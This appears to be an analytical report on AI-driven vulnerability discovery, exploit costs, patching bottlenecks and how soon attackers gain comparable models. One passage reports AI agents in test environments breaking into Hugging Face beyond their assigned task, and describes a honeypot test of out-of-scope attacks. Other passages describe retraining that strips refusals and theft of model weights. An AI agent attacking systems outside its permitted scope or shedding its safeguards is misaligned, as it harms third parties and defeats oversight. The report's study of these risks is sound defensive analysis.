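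Gooding (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra had already scored 100% on ExploitBench. A general model can therefore become very good at exploitation without being sold as a security model. This makes it less likely that offensive and defensive skills can be separated in the most capable models, because a developer who wants a model that can work on a hard programming problem for hours will probably end up with one that can write exploits.

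OpenAI separates defence from attack in Astra by restricting what the public version will do. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes a model that reviews and patches code but will not create proof-of-concept exploits. This fits Astra's result on Vals AI's benchmark, where it seems to have repaired most of the programs and crashed none. To an ordinary customer, the public version looks much like the ideal of a model that can only defend, but it still has attack skills and refuses requests to use them.

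### Keeping an attacking model within bounds

OpenAI tried to teach GPT-6 Cyber which targets it may attack. *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities "while staying within the scope that researchers set". In security testing, the scope is the list of systems the tester has permission to attack.

OpenAI had a pressing reason to do this. In July 2026, AI agents in its test environments broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while working on an assigned task. OpenAI drew on the incident to build a test called ExploitGym Honeypot. The agent gets a difficult assignment surrounded by supporting services that are deliberately easy to break into, and attacking any of them counts as a violation.

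Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs (about one in 1,400), compared with 5.51% (about one in 18) for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Both figures come from runs without the safety instructions that OpenAI adds when it deploys the model. With those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never went out of bounds. For a company that runs thousands of security tests, this reduction may be more useful than a few more points on an exploit benchmark.

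OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so it may not catch a different kind of failure. Scope training also helps keep a model within its instructions, but it does much less to stop a user who lies about which systems they are authorised to test. A criminal can list a victim's server as an authorised target, and the model has no reliable way to check who owns it. OpenAI therefore still has to decide whom to trust before it gives anyone access.

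### Whether refusals and forgetting survive retraining

Further training can remove nearly all of a model's refusals. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber from Sol, which complied with 2.0% of advanced requests, and the new model complied with 95.0%. OpenAI had its own training data and plenty of computing power, which an outsider would not have. But the result leaves little doubt that Sol's refusals hid abilities it already had, especially since Sol was better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at some of the work.

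*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, examines gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. It warns that despite the model's extensive safety training, an attacker might retrain it to stop following OpenAI's refusal policies, and it could then comply with dangerous requests in cybersecurity or biology. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, says more bluntly that a developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, and that people can then remove its safeguards and run copies on private systems where nobody can monitor them.

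Google and Microsoft have not released the weights of their small specialist models, so customers can't retrain them. For now, the safeguards on these models only have to withstand requests worded to get around them, unless someone steals the weights. If a company released such a model openly, its refusals would be a poor reason to think it safe, because users could retrain it to stop refusing.

Forgetting could in principle last longer than a refusal, because an attacker would have to restore the missing knowledge. Microsoft has not published a test of whether retraining restores what MAI-Cyber-1-Flash forgot. Such a test would be little help in judging the risk from exploits, because Microsoft targeted other subjects. A developer can also leave dangerous material out from the start. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets before the model's main training.

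That approach suits biology better than computer security. A developer loses little by leaving out material about viruses that infect people, because a model can program very well without it. But repairing memory errors requires knowledge of how programs use memory and what happens when they misuse it, and so does writing exploits. A developer could remove finished exploits and attack tutorials from the training data, but removing everything that helps with exploitation would also remove much of what the model needs to write good patches.

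## Does cheap bug-finding help defenders more than attackers?

Cheaper models make both defenders and attackers more productive. Defenders gain more only if they fix most of the flaws they find before attackers exploit them. In 2026, AI sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them, and repair now looks like the main limit on how much cheap scanning can improve security.

### When both sides search harder

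Scholars of war call the relative advantage of attackers and defenders the offence-defence balance. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) quotes a standard definition, the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks". *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people also use the term for other things, such as the incentive to attack or the extent of the damage. These measures can give different results. For example, PHP2Shell caused defenders enormous trouble, but by the end of October it had not led to a known wave of mass break-ins.

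In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. According to the summary in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), they found that in cybersecurity, extra investment tends to help attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high.

The reason is overlap. Suppose a program has N flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker has is

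N × p × (1 − p)

If software has 100 flaws and each side independently finds 10% of them, the attacker finds on average 9 that the defender misses. That number rises to 25 when each side finds half of the flaws, and falls back to 9 when each finds 90%. Two sides that search only a little rarely find the same flaw, so most of what the attacker finds stays unfixed. When both search thoroughly, the defender has already found nearly everything the attacker finds.

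Real defenders do not fix everything. If they fix only a share f of their finds in time, the attacker is left with N × p × (1 − f × p) usable flaws. For a program with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defender fixes all its finds | Defender fixes 80% in time | Defender fixes 50% in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 30.0 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
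| 99% | 1.0 | 20.6 | 50.0 |

A defender who fixes 80% of the flaws it finds starts to benefit from more searching by both sides once each side finds about 63% of all flaws. Even then, the attacker can still use at least 20 of every 100 flaws. If the defender fixes half or less of what it finds, every improvement in search that both sides share helps the attacker.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* adds the caveat that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. If an attacker invests and the defender does nothing, the attacker will gain at any level of technology. This is a serious concern for the organisations the paper studies, because their security lags behind that of other organisations.

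The result also does not carry over to every technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military scenarios, with missiles probably favouring the attacker. It adds that even a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker model. Defenders have better prospects in software because developers can change the code under attack, and once they have removed a flaw, a better model cannot find it in the new version.

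### Do the flaws run out?

Repairing a flaw hinders attackers more if the program has few flaws, because if it has a great many, they can find another. Security researchers have argued about this for more than twenty years.

Eric Rescorla was pessimistic in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). Rescorla found little evidence that discoveries of flaws in a program become rarer as people fix them. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can study it and target everyone who has not installed it. If the supply of flaws hardly shrinks, this harm could outweigh the benefit of finding them.

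In 2014 Dan Geer, a security specialist, proposed that the US government outbid everyone else for vulnerabilities and then publish them all. He acknowledged that this could disarm attackers only if flaws were sparse. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, made the same distinction between sparse and plentiful flaws that year when discussing whether intelligence agencies should keep the flaws they find or report them.

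One way to estimate how many flaws a program has is to have two teams search it independently and count the flaws that both find. Suppose each team finds 100. If 60 are the same, each team has found 60% of the other's flaws, and presumably about 60% of all of them, which puts the total near 167. If only five are the same, the total is nearer 2,000, and fixing every flaw one team found would still leave the other with 95.

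Older estimates of this overlap were fairly low. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of flaws in browsers and other software and put the figure at 15% to 20%. Exploit collectors may prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find, which would explain some of the difference.

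Several cases from 2026 suggest much more overlap between the bugs that separate searchers find. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, flagged patterns in dnsmasq, a networking program, that matched four of six vulnerabilities later registered and fixed. Hyunwoo Kim privately reported a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag under an embargo until 12 May, but an unrelated third party broke the embargo on 7 May. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reported that the patches were still not all available. In the PHP2Shell case, Calif and OpenAI reported the same root cause on the same day, although Calif was working in an OpenAI programme and the two searches may have had a lot in common.

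These cases aren't a random sample, so they can't replace RAND's percentage. But two people who use similar models will probably find similar flaws. This partly helps defenders, because the flaws they repair are more likely to be the ones attackers would have found. It also means that a flaw stays secret for less time, so a slow repair is more dangerous than it was in 2017.

### One open flaw is enough

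An attacker usually needs only one way in. Suppose defenders find 90% of the flaws in a program and fix 80% of those in time. They have then closed 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the flaws. If an attacker finds three flaws, the chance that at least one is still open is

1 − 0.72³ = 63%

Now suppose better tools let defenders find 99% of the flaws and fix 95% of those in time. That closes 94% of all the flaws, and the attacker's chance of getting in falls to 17%. But if cheap search also lets the attacker find ten flaws instead of three, the chance rises to 46%, even though defenders have cut the share of open flaws from 28% to 6%. To bring the attacker's chance back down to 17%, defenders who find 99% of the flaws would have to fix more than 99% of those in time.

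Better scanning alone would achieve little in the original example. A scanner that found every flaw would lower the attacker's chance only from 63% to 49%, because a fifth of the flaws would still be unfixed. Fixing everything the original scanner found would lower it to 27%.

The calculation assumes that each of the attacker's flaws is open or closed independently of the others, and that attackers are equally likely to find a flaw whether or not defenders found it. Neither assumption is quite true. If both sides use similar models, attackers will mostly find flaws that defenders have also found, so the attacker's real chance is lower. Flaws on the same neglected server also tend to be open or closed together. If the three flaws in the first example were always all open or all closed, the chance would be 28% instead of 63%, but whenever the attack worked, the attacker could use any of the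 three.

### Source code, early access and old machines

Defenders have some advantages that these calculations leave out. A company can scan its code before release, when no attacker has seen it and no customer needs a patch. It also has tests, design notes and staff who remember why a function works as it does. Vetted defenders may also get access to a model before attackers do. And one repair can protect millions of users, so a scan can be worth its cost even if no single user would find it worth paying for.

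Access to source code gives defenders an advantage only when the code is private, and anyone can download the code of Linux, Firefox and PHP. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* recounts the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that public code nevertheless helps defenders more, because software flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers who know about a flaw are prompted to repair it. Swire contrasted this with an army's minefield, where publishing the location of the mines would help the enemy and bring little useful advice. His argument relies on programmers having time to respond. When a cheap model can produce hundreds of findings in a day, known flaws may go unrepaired for months.

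Attackers can choose their victims. Suppose 80 companies out of 100 fix 94% of their flaws and the other 20 never install a patch. An attacker who knows of three flaws has a 17% chance of getting into any one of the 80 and is certain to get into any of the 20. An attacker who only wants money has no reason to target the 80. This attacker can also study each new patch to find the flaw it fixes, which will still be in the code the 20 companies run.

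*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats how to steer this balance towards safety as an open question. For software, the number of flaws repaired gives at least part of an answer, and OpenAI published unusually informative figures on repairs in November 2026.

### 948 ways to take control of Linux

Most of the world's servers run the Linux operating system, whose kernel controls what each program and user may do. In October 2026, OpenAI searched the kernel for flaws that let someone with an ordinary account gain root privileges, the highest level of control. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes the system used for the search as an autonomous pipeline that finds, exploits and patches vulnerabilities.

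The search began by narrowing down the code. According to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), AI agents chose 2.8 million lines that looked most likely to contain flaws, about 7% of the total. Other agents looked for suspected flaws in those lines, tried to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine, developed exploits and wrote patches. People then checked every exploit and patch. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the numbers at each stage:

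- The agents identified 2,308 suspected flaws.
- They reproduced 1,724 of these.
- They wrote 1,169 working exploits that gained root privileges, and proofs of concept for another 291 cases where the kernel leaked information.
- The exploits used 948 distinct flaws, since several exploits could rely on the same one.

Exploiting 948 Linux kernel flaws took AI agents about 30 hours and $1,213,430 in API credits, according to Amprazis (2026) in *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες*. That is about $1,280 per exploited flaw for the whole process from discovery to patch, a figure Kovacs (2026) also gives in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. Contests pay $20,000 to $70,000 for one such exploit, which by Amprazis' account would make the full set worth $18.9 million to $66.3 million. No buyer would pay that much, because prices would collapse if someone offered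 948 at once. The comparison mainly shows that these exploits now cost far less to produce than people still pay for them.

According to Shao and to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), the model was GPT-6 Cyber, a permissive specialist, but OpenNET names two earlier OpenAI models. The study is therefore evidence about what a thorough search costs with a large model. A small specialist might do the early stages for much less, but nobody has shown that it could write the exploits.

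Stronger models seem to find flaws that weaker ones missed. In July, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the kernel and exploited 166 flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. In October, the newer model exploited more than five times as many for a little over twice the money, even though Linux developers had spent three more months fixing flaws. If the July run had found nearly all the flaws, the October run would have found few. Whether flaws are sparse therefore depends on the model used to find them.

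Shao reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, so the other 360 had already been found. A known flaw can still be exploitable if its fix is unfinished or has not reached the version being tested. OpenAI used a standard Linux distribution, so ordinary users may well have been exposed to many of these 360 flaws, and finding more bugs would not have protected them from those flaws.

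### How many of the flaws got fixed

OpenAI sent hundreds of reports and proposed patches to the kernel's maintainers, starting with the most urgent. According to Radar Digital, the kernel had fixes for 61 of the flaws by the end of the ten days OpenAI spent running the system and analysing the results. Another 43 patches were in preparation, and developers were discussing 299 flaws in public. The 61 fixes amount to 6% of the exploited flaws, and some of the fixes came from the Linux community's own work.

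OpenAI describes the maintainers, who fixed 61 flaws in ten days, as moving quickly, and by any normal standard they are. But at that rate they would need about five months to fix 948 flaws, and OpenAI's two runs were only about three months apart. If each new run found as many flaws as the last, the backlog would keep growing. The pace could rise as maintainers get used to the reports, or fall once they have dealt with the easiest ones.

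The 299 flaws under public discussion also pose a risk because attackers can read about them before fixes are ready. Linux developers do much of their work on open mailing lists, which lets many people check a fix but exposes the flaw to anyone reading. Even after the kernel is fixed, machines stay exposed until the companies that package Linux include the fix in an update and operators install it, which usually requires a restart.

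OpenAI also had to slow down for human review. According to Axios, as quoted by Slashdot, researchers reviewed the findings before reporting flaws and fixes to maintainers. If checking each exploit and its patch took four hours, reviewing all 948 from the 30-hour run would take about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work. At $100 an hour, the review would add nearly a third to the cost. OpenAI can afford that, but very few open-source projects could.

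### Firefox before and after a contest

OpenAI also used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. A browser opens pages from strangers, so these flaws could matter more to most people than a Linux flaw that an attacker needs an account to exploit. Fixes for Firefox also reach users more easily, because Mozilla controls its releases and the browser normally updates itself.

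An earlier case shows how much one quick repair can help defenders. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.5 to find a flaw in how Firefox runs WebAssembly, a format for fast programs in web pages. Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays people to break into popular software. SiliconANGLE reports that contestants then withdrew five of the six entries against Firefox.

The timing suggests that several contestants had been relying on the same flaw, although the withdrawals could have had other causes. If so, one patch blocked several teams' attacks, and flaws good enough to break into Firefox must have been scarce in the spring, at least for people with the tools of the time. The 81 later finds suggest that such flaws were not scarce. Both could be true if the contestants had run out of flaws they could find but a stronger model could still find more.

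### More reports than maintainers can handle

Finding flaws used to take so much skill that maintainers received a manageable number of serious reports. AI removes that limit. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) predicts that capable models will soon create "a firehose of bug reports" for already overstretched open-source maintainers. Trail of Bits is a security company that works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, a programme meant to find flaws in open-source projects before attackers do and help fix them. The programme covered 19 projects when OpenAI announced it on 22 June 2026 and more than 30 by 2 July.

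OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that many maintainers must sort through more reports, more quickly, with "the same limited time and resources". The programme therefore has security engineers review the findings first and help write the patches. This is an improvement because it moves some of the work from volunteers to paid professionals, but far more open-source projects matter than the 30 in the programme.

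A bad report takes as long to read as a good one. At PHP, at most 13% of the reports that the security team settled between July and mid-October led to a published vulnerability. At that rate, a team with time to examine ten reports a week would confirm little more than one flaw. If 80% of the reports were sound, it would confirm eight, and the main constraint would become the time needed to fix them. In OpenAI's Linux run, the agents could reproduce 75% of their suspected flaws and could discard the rest before a maintainer had to read them.

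Someone with a cheap model and no harness has little reason to be so careful. A mistaken report costs a few cents to send but may take up a maintainer's afternoon. Mistakes are less of a problem for attackers, because they find out whether an exploit works by running it and their failures never go into anyone's queue.

Some AI work reduces the maintainers' load over time. Trail of Bits had GPT-5.5-Cyber build a set of fuzzing tools for zlib, a data-compression library, in one day, a job that used to require specialist knowledge. If maintainers keep using such tools, they can catch new flaws before release. Old code will still need attention. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's models found a 23-year-old flaw in the kernel of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its careful security.

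### PHP2Shell in a hundred days

The PHP emergency of October 2026 is a useful test because defenders did the hard part first. Calif's audit took less than two weeks to show how serious the old fault was, but the repair took exactly 100 days from that report to completion:

| Day | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw |
| 67 | 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit it |
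| 71 | 21 October | PHP releases the fixes |
| 76 | 26 October | Another serious PHP flaw is public, with no emergency patch |
| 100 | 19 November | PHP completes the first repair and patches more critical flaws |

If AI had halved the time Calif spent on discovery, everyone would have been safe about six days earlier. Halving the time from report to release would have saved five weeks and got the fix out well before the first known attempt to exploit the bug. Several security companies besides Amazon saw attempts before the patches appeared, and proofs of concept were emerging too, according to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026). The next day, *PHP releases emergency fixes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that some of the world's biggest websites said hackers had targeted them.

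Keeping a flaw secret for longer gives maintainers more time to write a good patch, but it also gives others more time to find or leak the flaw. If the chance of that is 5% each week, the risk is 14% over three weeks and 40% over ten. If AI makes rediscovery more common, the weekly risk rises and long secrecy becomes harder to justify. But a shorter deadline gives maintainers less time to get the patch right, and PHP's fix was incomplete even after ten weeks of preparation.

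The further flaw of 26 October shows how quickly people can find more problems once they look closely at one part of a program. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, describes it as another route to remote code execution. It may be among the seven critical flaws that PHP patched on 19 November. If so, attackers knew about the flaw for more than three weeks before operators had an official fix.

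The October release fixed PHP 8.2 to 8.5. Sites running 8.1 or older were the hardest to protect, according to Digital Matters' *PHP2Shell* (2026). Their owners often have to upgrade PHP before they can install an official fix, and upgrading may break old plugins or custom code. A shop owner whose website a freelancer built in 2019 may not know which version it runs or who could upgrade it.

Even where a patch is easy to install, some servers stay vulnerable for a long time. If owners patch half of the remaining servers each week, about 6% are still vulnerable after four weeks, which is more than 300,000 out of five million. The real share is probably higher, since some owners never install patches. A criminal with a cheap scanner can search for those unpatched servers.

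### What automatic patching changes

OpenAI is responding to the bottleneck by automating more of the repair. In June it presented the next stage of Daybreak as a move past discovery and towards "end-to-end patch automation". Models can already write many correct patches, and the Linux run produced a proposed patch for each of its 948 exploited flaws. This helps maintainers because checking a good patch is usually quicker than writing one.

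Writing patches faster saves limited time because each patch must still be reviewed, tested and installed. Suppose a repair takes 5 days to write, 25 to review and test, and 40 to reach most users. A model that wrote the patch instantly would cut the total from 70 days to 65. Halving the time for the other steps would cut it to 37.5, even if a person still wrote the patch. AI can also help with review by writing tests or looking for other ways to trigger the same fault, though a maintainer has to trust the results.

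Automatic installation would save the most time, and browsers and phones already update this way, but it is riskier for servers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, so a hospital or bank has good reason to test an update before accepting it. AI-written patches could make operators even more cautious, since some of these patches stop a crash without repairing the underlying fault. A sensible compromise would be to install a patch automatically on a small share of machines, then on the rest only if nothing breaks. However, organisations with the oldest software tend to lack the money and staff to do this.

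Companies can avoid much of this trouble with new code by scanning each change before release, and this is probably where cheap scanning most clearly favours defenders. It helps less with code already in use. The next few years could be worse for that code than the last few, because finding old flaws has become cheaper before most owners can install fixes more quickly.

Defenders can also make flaws harder to reach without repairing each one. OpenAI tried its Linux exploits in the hardened environment of kernelCTF, a Google contest for breaking into the kernel. That environment exposes much less of the kernel to an ordinary user. OpenNET reports that 21 exploits gained root privileges there. If OpenAI tried all 948 flaws, the restrictions stopped about 98% of them. Twenty-one is still a lot, since contestants had demonstrated only 26 such exploits at kernelCTF in all of 2026. But an operator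 who can accept the restrictions can apply them immediately, while most of the patches are still waiting for review.

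## How soon do attackers get the same abilities?

The head start Google wants to give vetted defenders helps only if they find flaws, repair them and install the patches before attackers have a model about as good. PHP's maintainers needed 100 days to finish repairing one flaw, PHP2Shell, so a three-month head start would have ended before they were done.

### Estimates of the head start

Anthropic expects many other companies to develop models in the class of Claude Mythos within six to 12 months, according to SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. Counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, that is between October 2026 and April 2027. Flynn promises defenders a "vital adaptation window" and OpenAI warns of "a narrowing window to prepare", but neither says how long it will last.

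A rival company may restrict its model too, so attackers gain most when somebody releases a comparable open-weight model. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent general benchmarks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found a shorter gap in cybersecurity of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

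AISI matched each open-weight model with closed models that did about as well and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, equalled Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of about four months. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of about seven months. AISI had fewer ranges than short tasks and gives the range results less weight.

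A few months can make a large difference at the current pace. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, and AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat that jump as quickly.

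### Longer for exploits than for bug-finding

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is still far behind the leading US models at writing exploits. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute and its US counterpart gave it 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine to exploit. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying, but it never managed to run code of its choice. The leading US models, with their outer safeguards off, did so for 20 flaws on average.

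Kimi K3 did better against a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and a real company might notice the failed attempts.

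*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can autonomously break into weakly defended companies. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports this conclusion. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on Irregular's set of long attack scenarios. Closed models first solved some of these scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 solved some by the summer, though less reliably than the best closed models.

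Cheap Chinese models have come much closer to the leading models at finding and repairing flaws. In November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored less than seven points below the leader on Vals AI's benchmark, and DeepSeek usually publishes its models' weights. The head start is therefore probably shorter than AISI's four to seven months for the work that small specialists do, though it is probably longer for exploits against well-protected software.

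Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). People who use their own hardware are mostly restricted to small models, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). Others can rent hardware, but they give up some privacy. AISI estimated that one full-length attempt on a cyber range cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

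### Copying a stronger model

Developers who are behind can save time through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

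Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

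According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's weak exploit results support the accusation. A possible explanation is that the public versions of American models refuse most requests for exploits, so their answers would give a model few examples to learn from. But a developer with less computing power, or with other priorities, could get the same results without copying anyone.

Distillation suits small specialists because a small model takes less hardware to train. Cisco's small security model learned mostly from examples that a cheap general model helped write. An attacker could distill any capable model that answers security questions, and wouldn't need access to Google's or Microsoft's specialist.

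### Stolen accounts and stolen weights

Commey also lists leaks, theft and access bought through intermediaries as routes to a restricted model. The more partners a programme has, the more likely it is that at least one will lose control of an account. Google's Fairwind has more than 650 partners. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control of an account in a given month (an invented figure), the chance of at least one doing so would be 48%. Google and OpenAI both require stronger logins. Access gained this way may also not last, because a provider that notices misuse can close the account.

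Nobody can take back stolen weights, and a thief could retrain the model to stop refusing. Small models are easier to steal and run. Someone could copy the 137 gigabytes of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash over a 100-megabit connection in about three hours and run the model on two chips. Copying a model as large as Kimi K3 would take more than two and a half days, assuming the same storage per parameter, and the thief would need a cluster to run it.

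### Fine-tuning on a gaming card

Attackers have little reason to steal a specialist model if they can make one. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that researchers fine-tuned on security-tool manuals and more than 300 write-ups from HackTheBox, a site where people practise breaking into deliberately vulnerable machines. It beat Llama-3-70B, a general model ten times its size, on a test of reasoning about such attacks. In another case, 1,000 worked examples more than doubled the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model, to 73%.

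The hardware can be modest too. *Towards Automated Pentesting with Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned its models on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card made for gaming PCs. It used LoRA, a method that freezes most of a model and trains a small number of added parameters.

These results come from practice exercises, and Llama-3-70B dates from 2024. Finding a new flaw in well-tested software is much harder than these exercises. The survey also cites a system that did substantially worse when it was not trained with reinforcement learning in practice environments, which takes more work to set up than a file of examples. But small models widen access to fine-tuning more than to any other route, because fine-tuning them requires neither a large budget nor anyone's permission.

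### The AISLE test

AISLE, a company that sells AI systems for finding and fixing flaws, argues that attackers and defenders can already do much of this with ordinary small models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it showcased several old flaws the model had found. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how AISLE gave the relevant code to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight.

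For the main test, AISLE extracted the one function that contained a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system for servers. It told eight models which data came from the network and asked each for a security assessment. The models had no tools and gave one answer each. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters per token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was harder, because it required reasoning about numbers that wrap around when they grow too large. AISLE graded these answers. After a reader's challenge, it also showed most of the models the FreeBSD function with the flaw repaired, generally three times each:

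| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the repaired code as safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | Not tested | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | Yes | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 2 of 3 | F |

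Three of the models called the repaired FreeBSD code vulnerable every time. They explained the original flaw correctly, but their success in finding it means less than it seems, because a program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would also have found it. GPT-OSS-120b is more impressive because it got everything in the table right using only 5.1 billion parameters per token, about as many as Microsoft's first specialist.

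AISLE also asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They gave plausible ideas, which AISLE did not test, and none proposed the method Mythos had used to fit its attack into a small space. Fort does not claim that the models could find and exploit the flaw on their own.

### Searching without being told where to look

A model that is given the right function doesn't have to search for it, which is arguably the hardest part. The question about OpenBSD also told the models to consider wraparound. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) left out such hints and gave five models the whole file, eight times each. None found either flaw reliably. When given only the FreeBSD function, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the flaw all eight times, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-plus did so six times.

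Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning software, makes a fair point about the search. But large models also failed the whole-file test, so the test is weak evidence that a larger model would solve the problem.

In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) ran a more controlled version with six of the showcased flaws. They gave each model the file containing the flaw, tools for reading code and three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none, although Kimi K2 suggested the most candidates. The comparison is unfair to Claude and Kimi because both models were older. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists belongs to Opus 4 from May 2025, and the Kimi version was about as old. The models mostly failed because they settled early on other suspicious code in the same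 file.

AISLE responded by building the search. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a deliberately simple scanner that has a cheap model write a briefing on each file, look for flaws and then check its own findings. With this scanner, GPT-OSS-120b found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs on the whole file, and GPT-OSS-20b found it in two of three. AISLE then ran GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, over about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants and reported several new bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed.

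All of this cost less than $100 in model fees, and AISLE published the scanner for anyone to use. AISLE has not reported finding the harder OpenBSD flaw again. Fort expects the scanner to miss most of the 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE's commercial system found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

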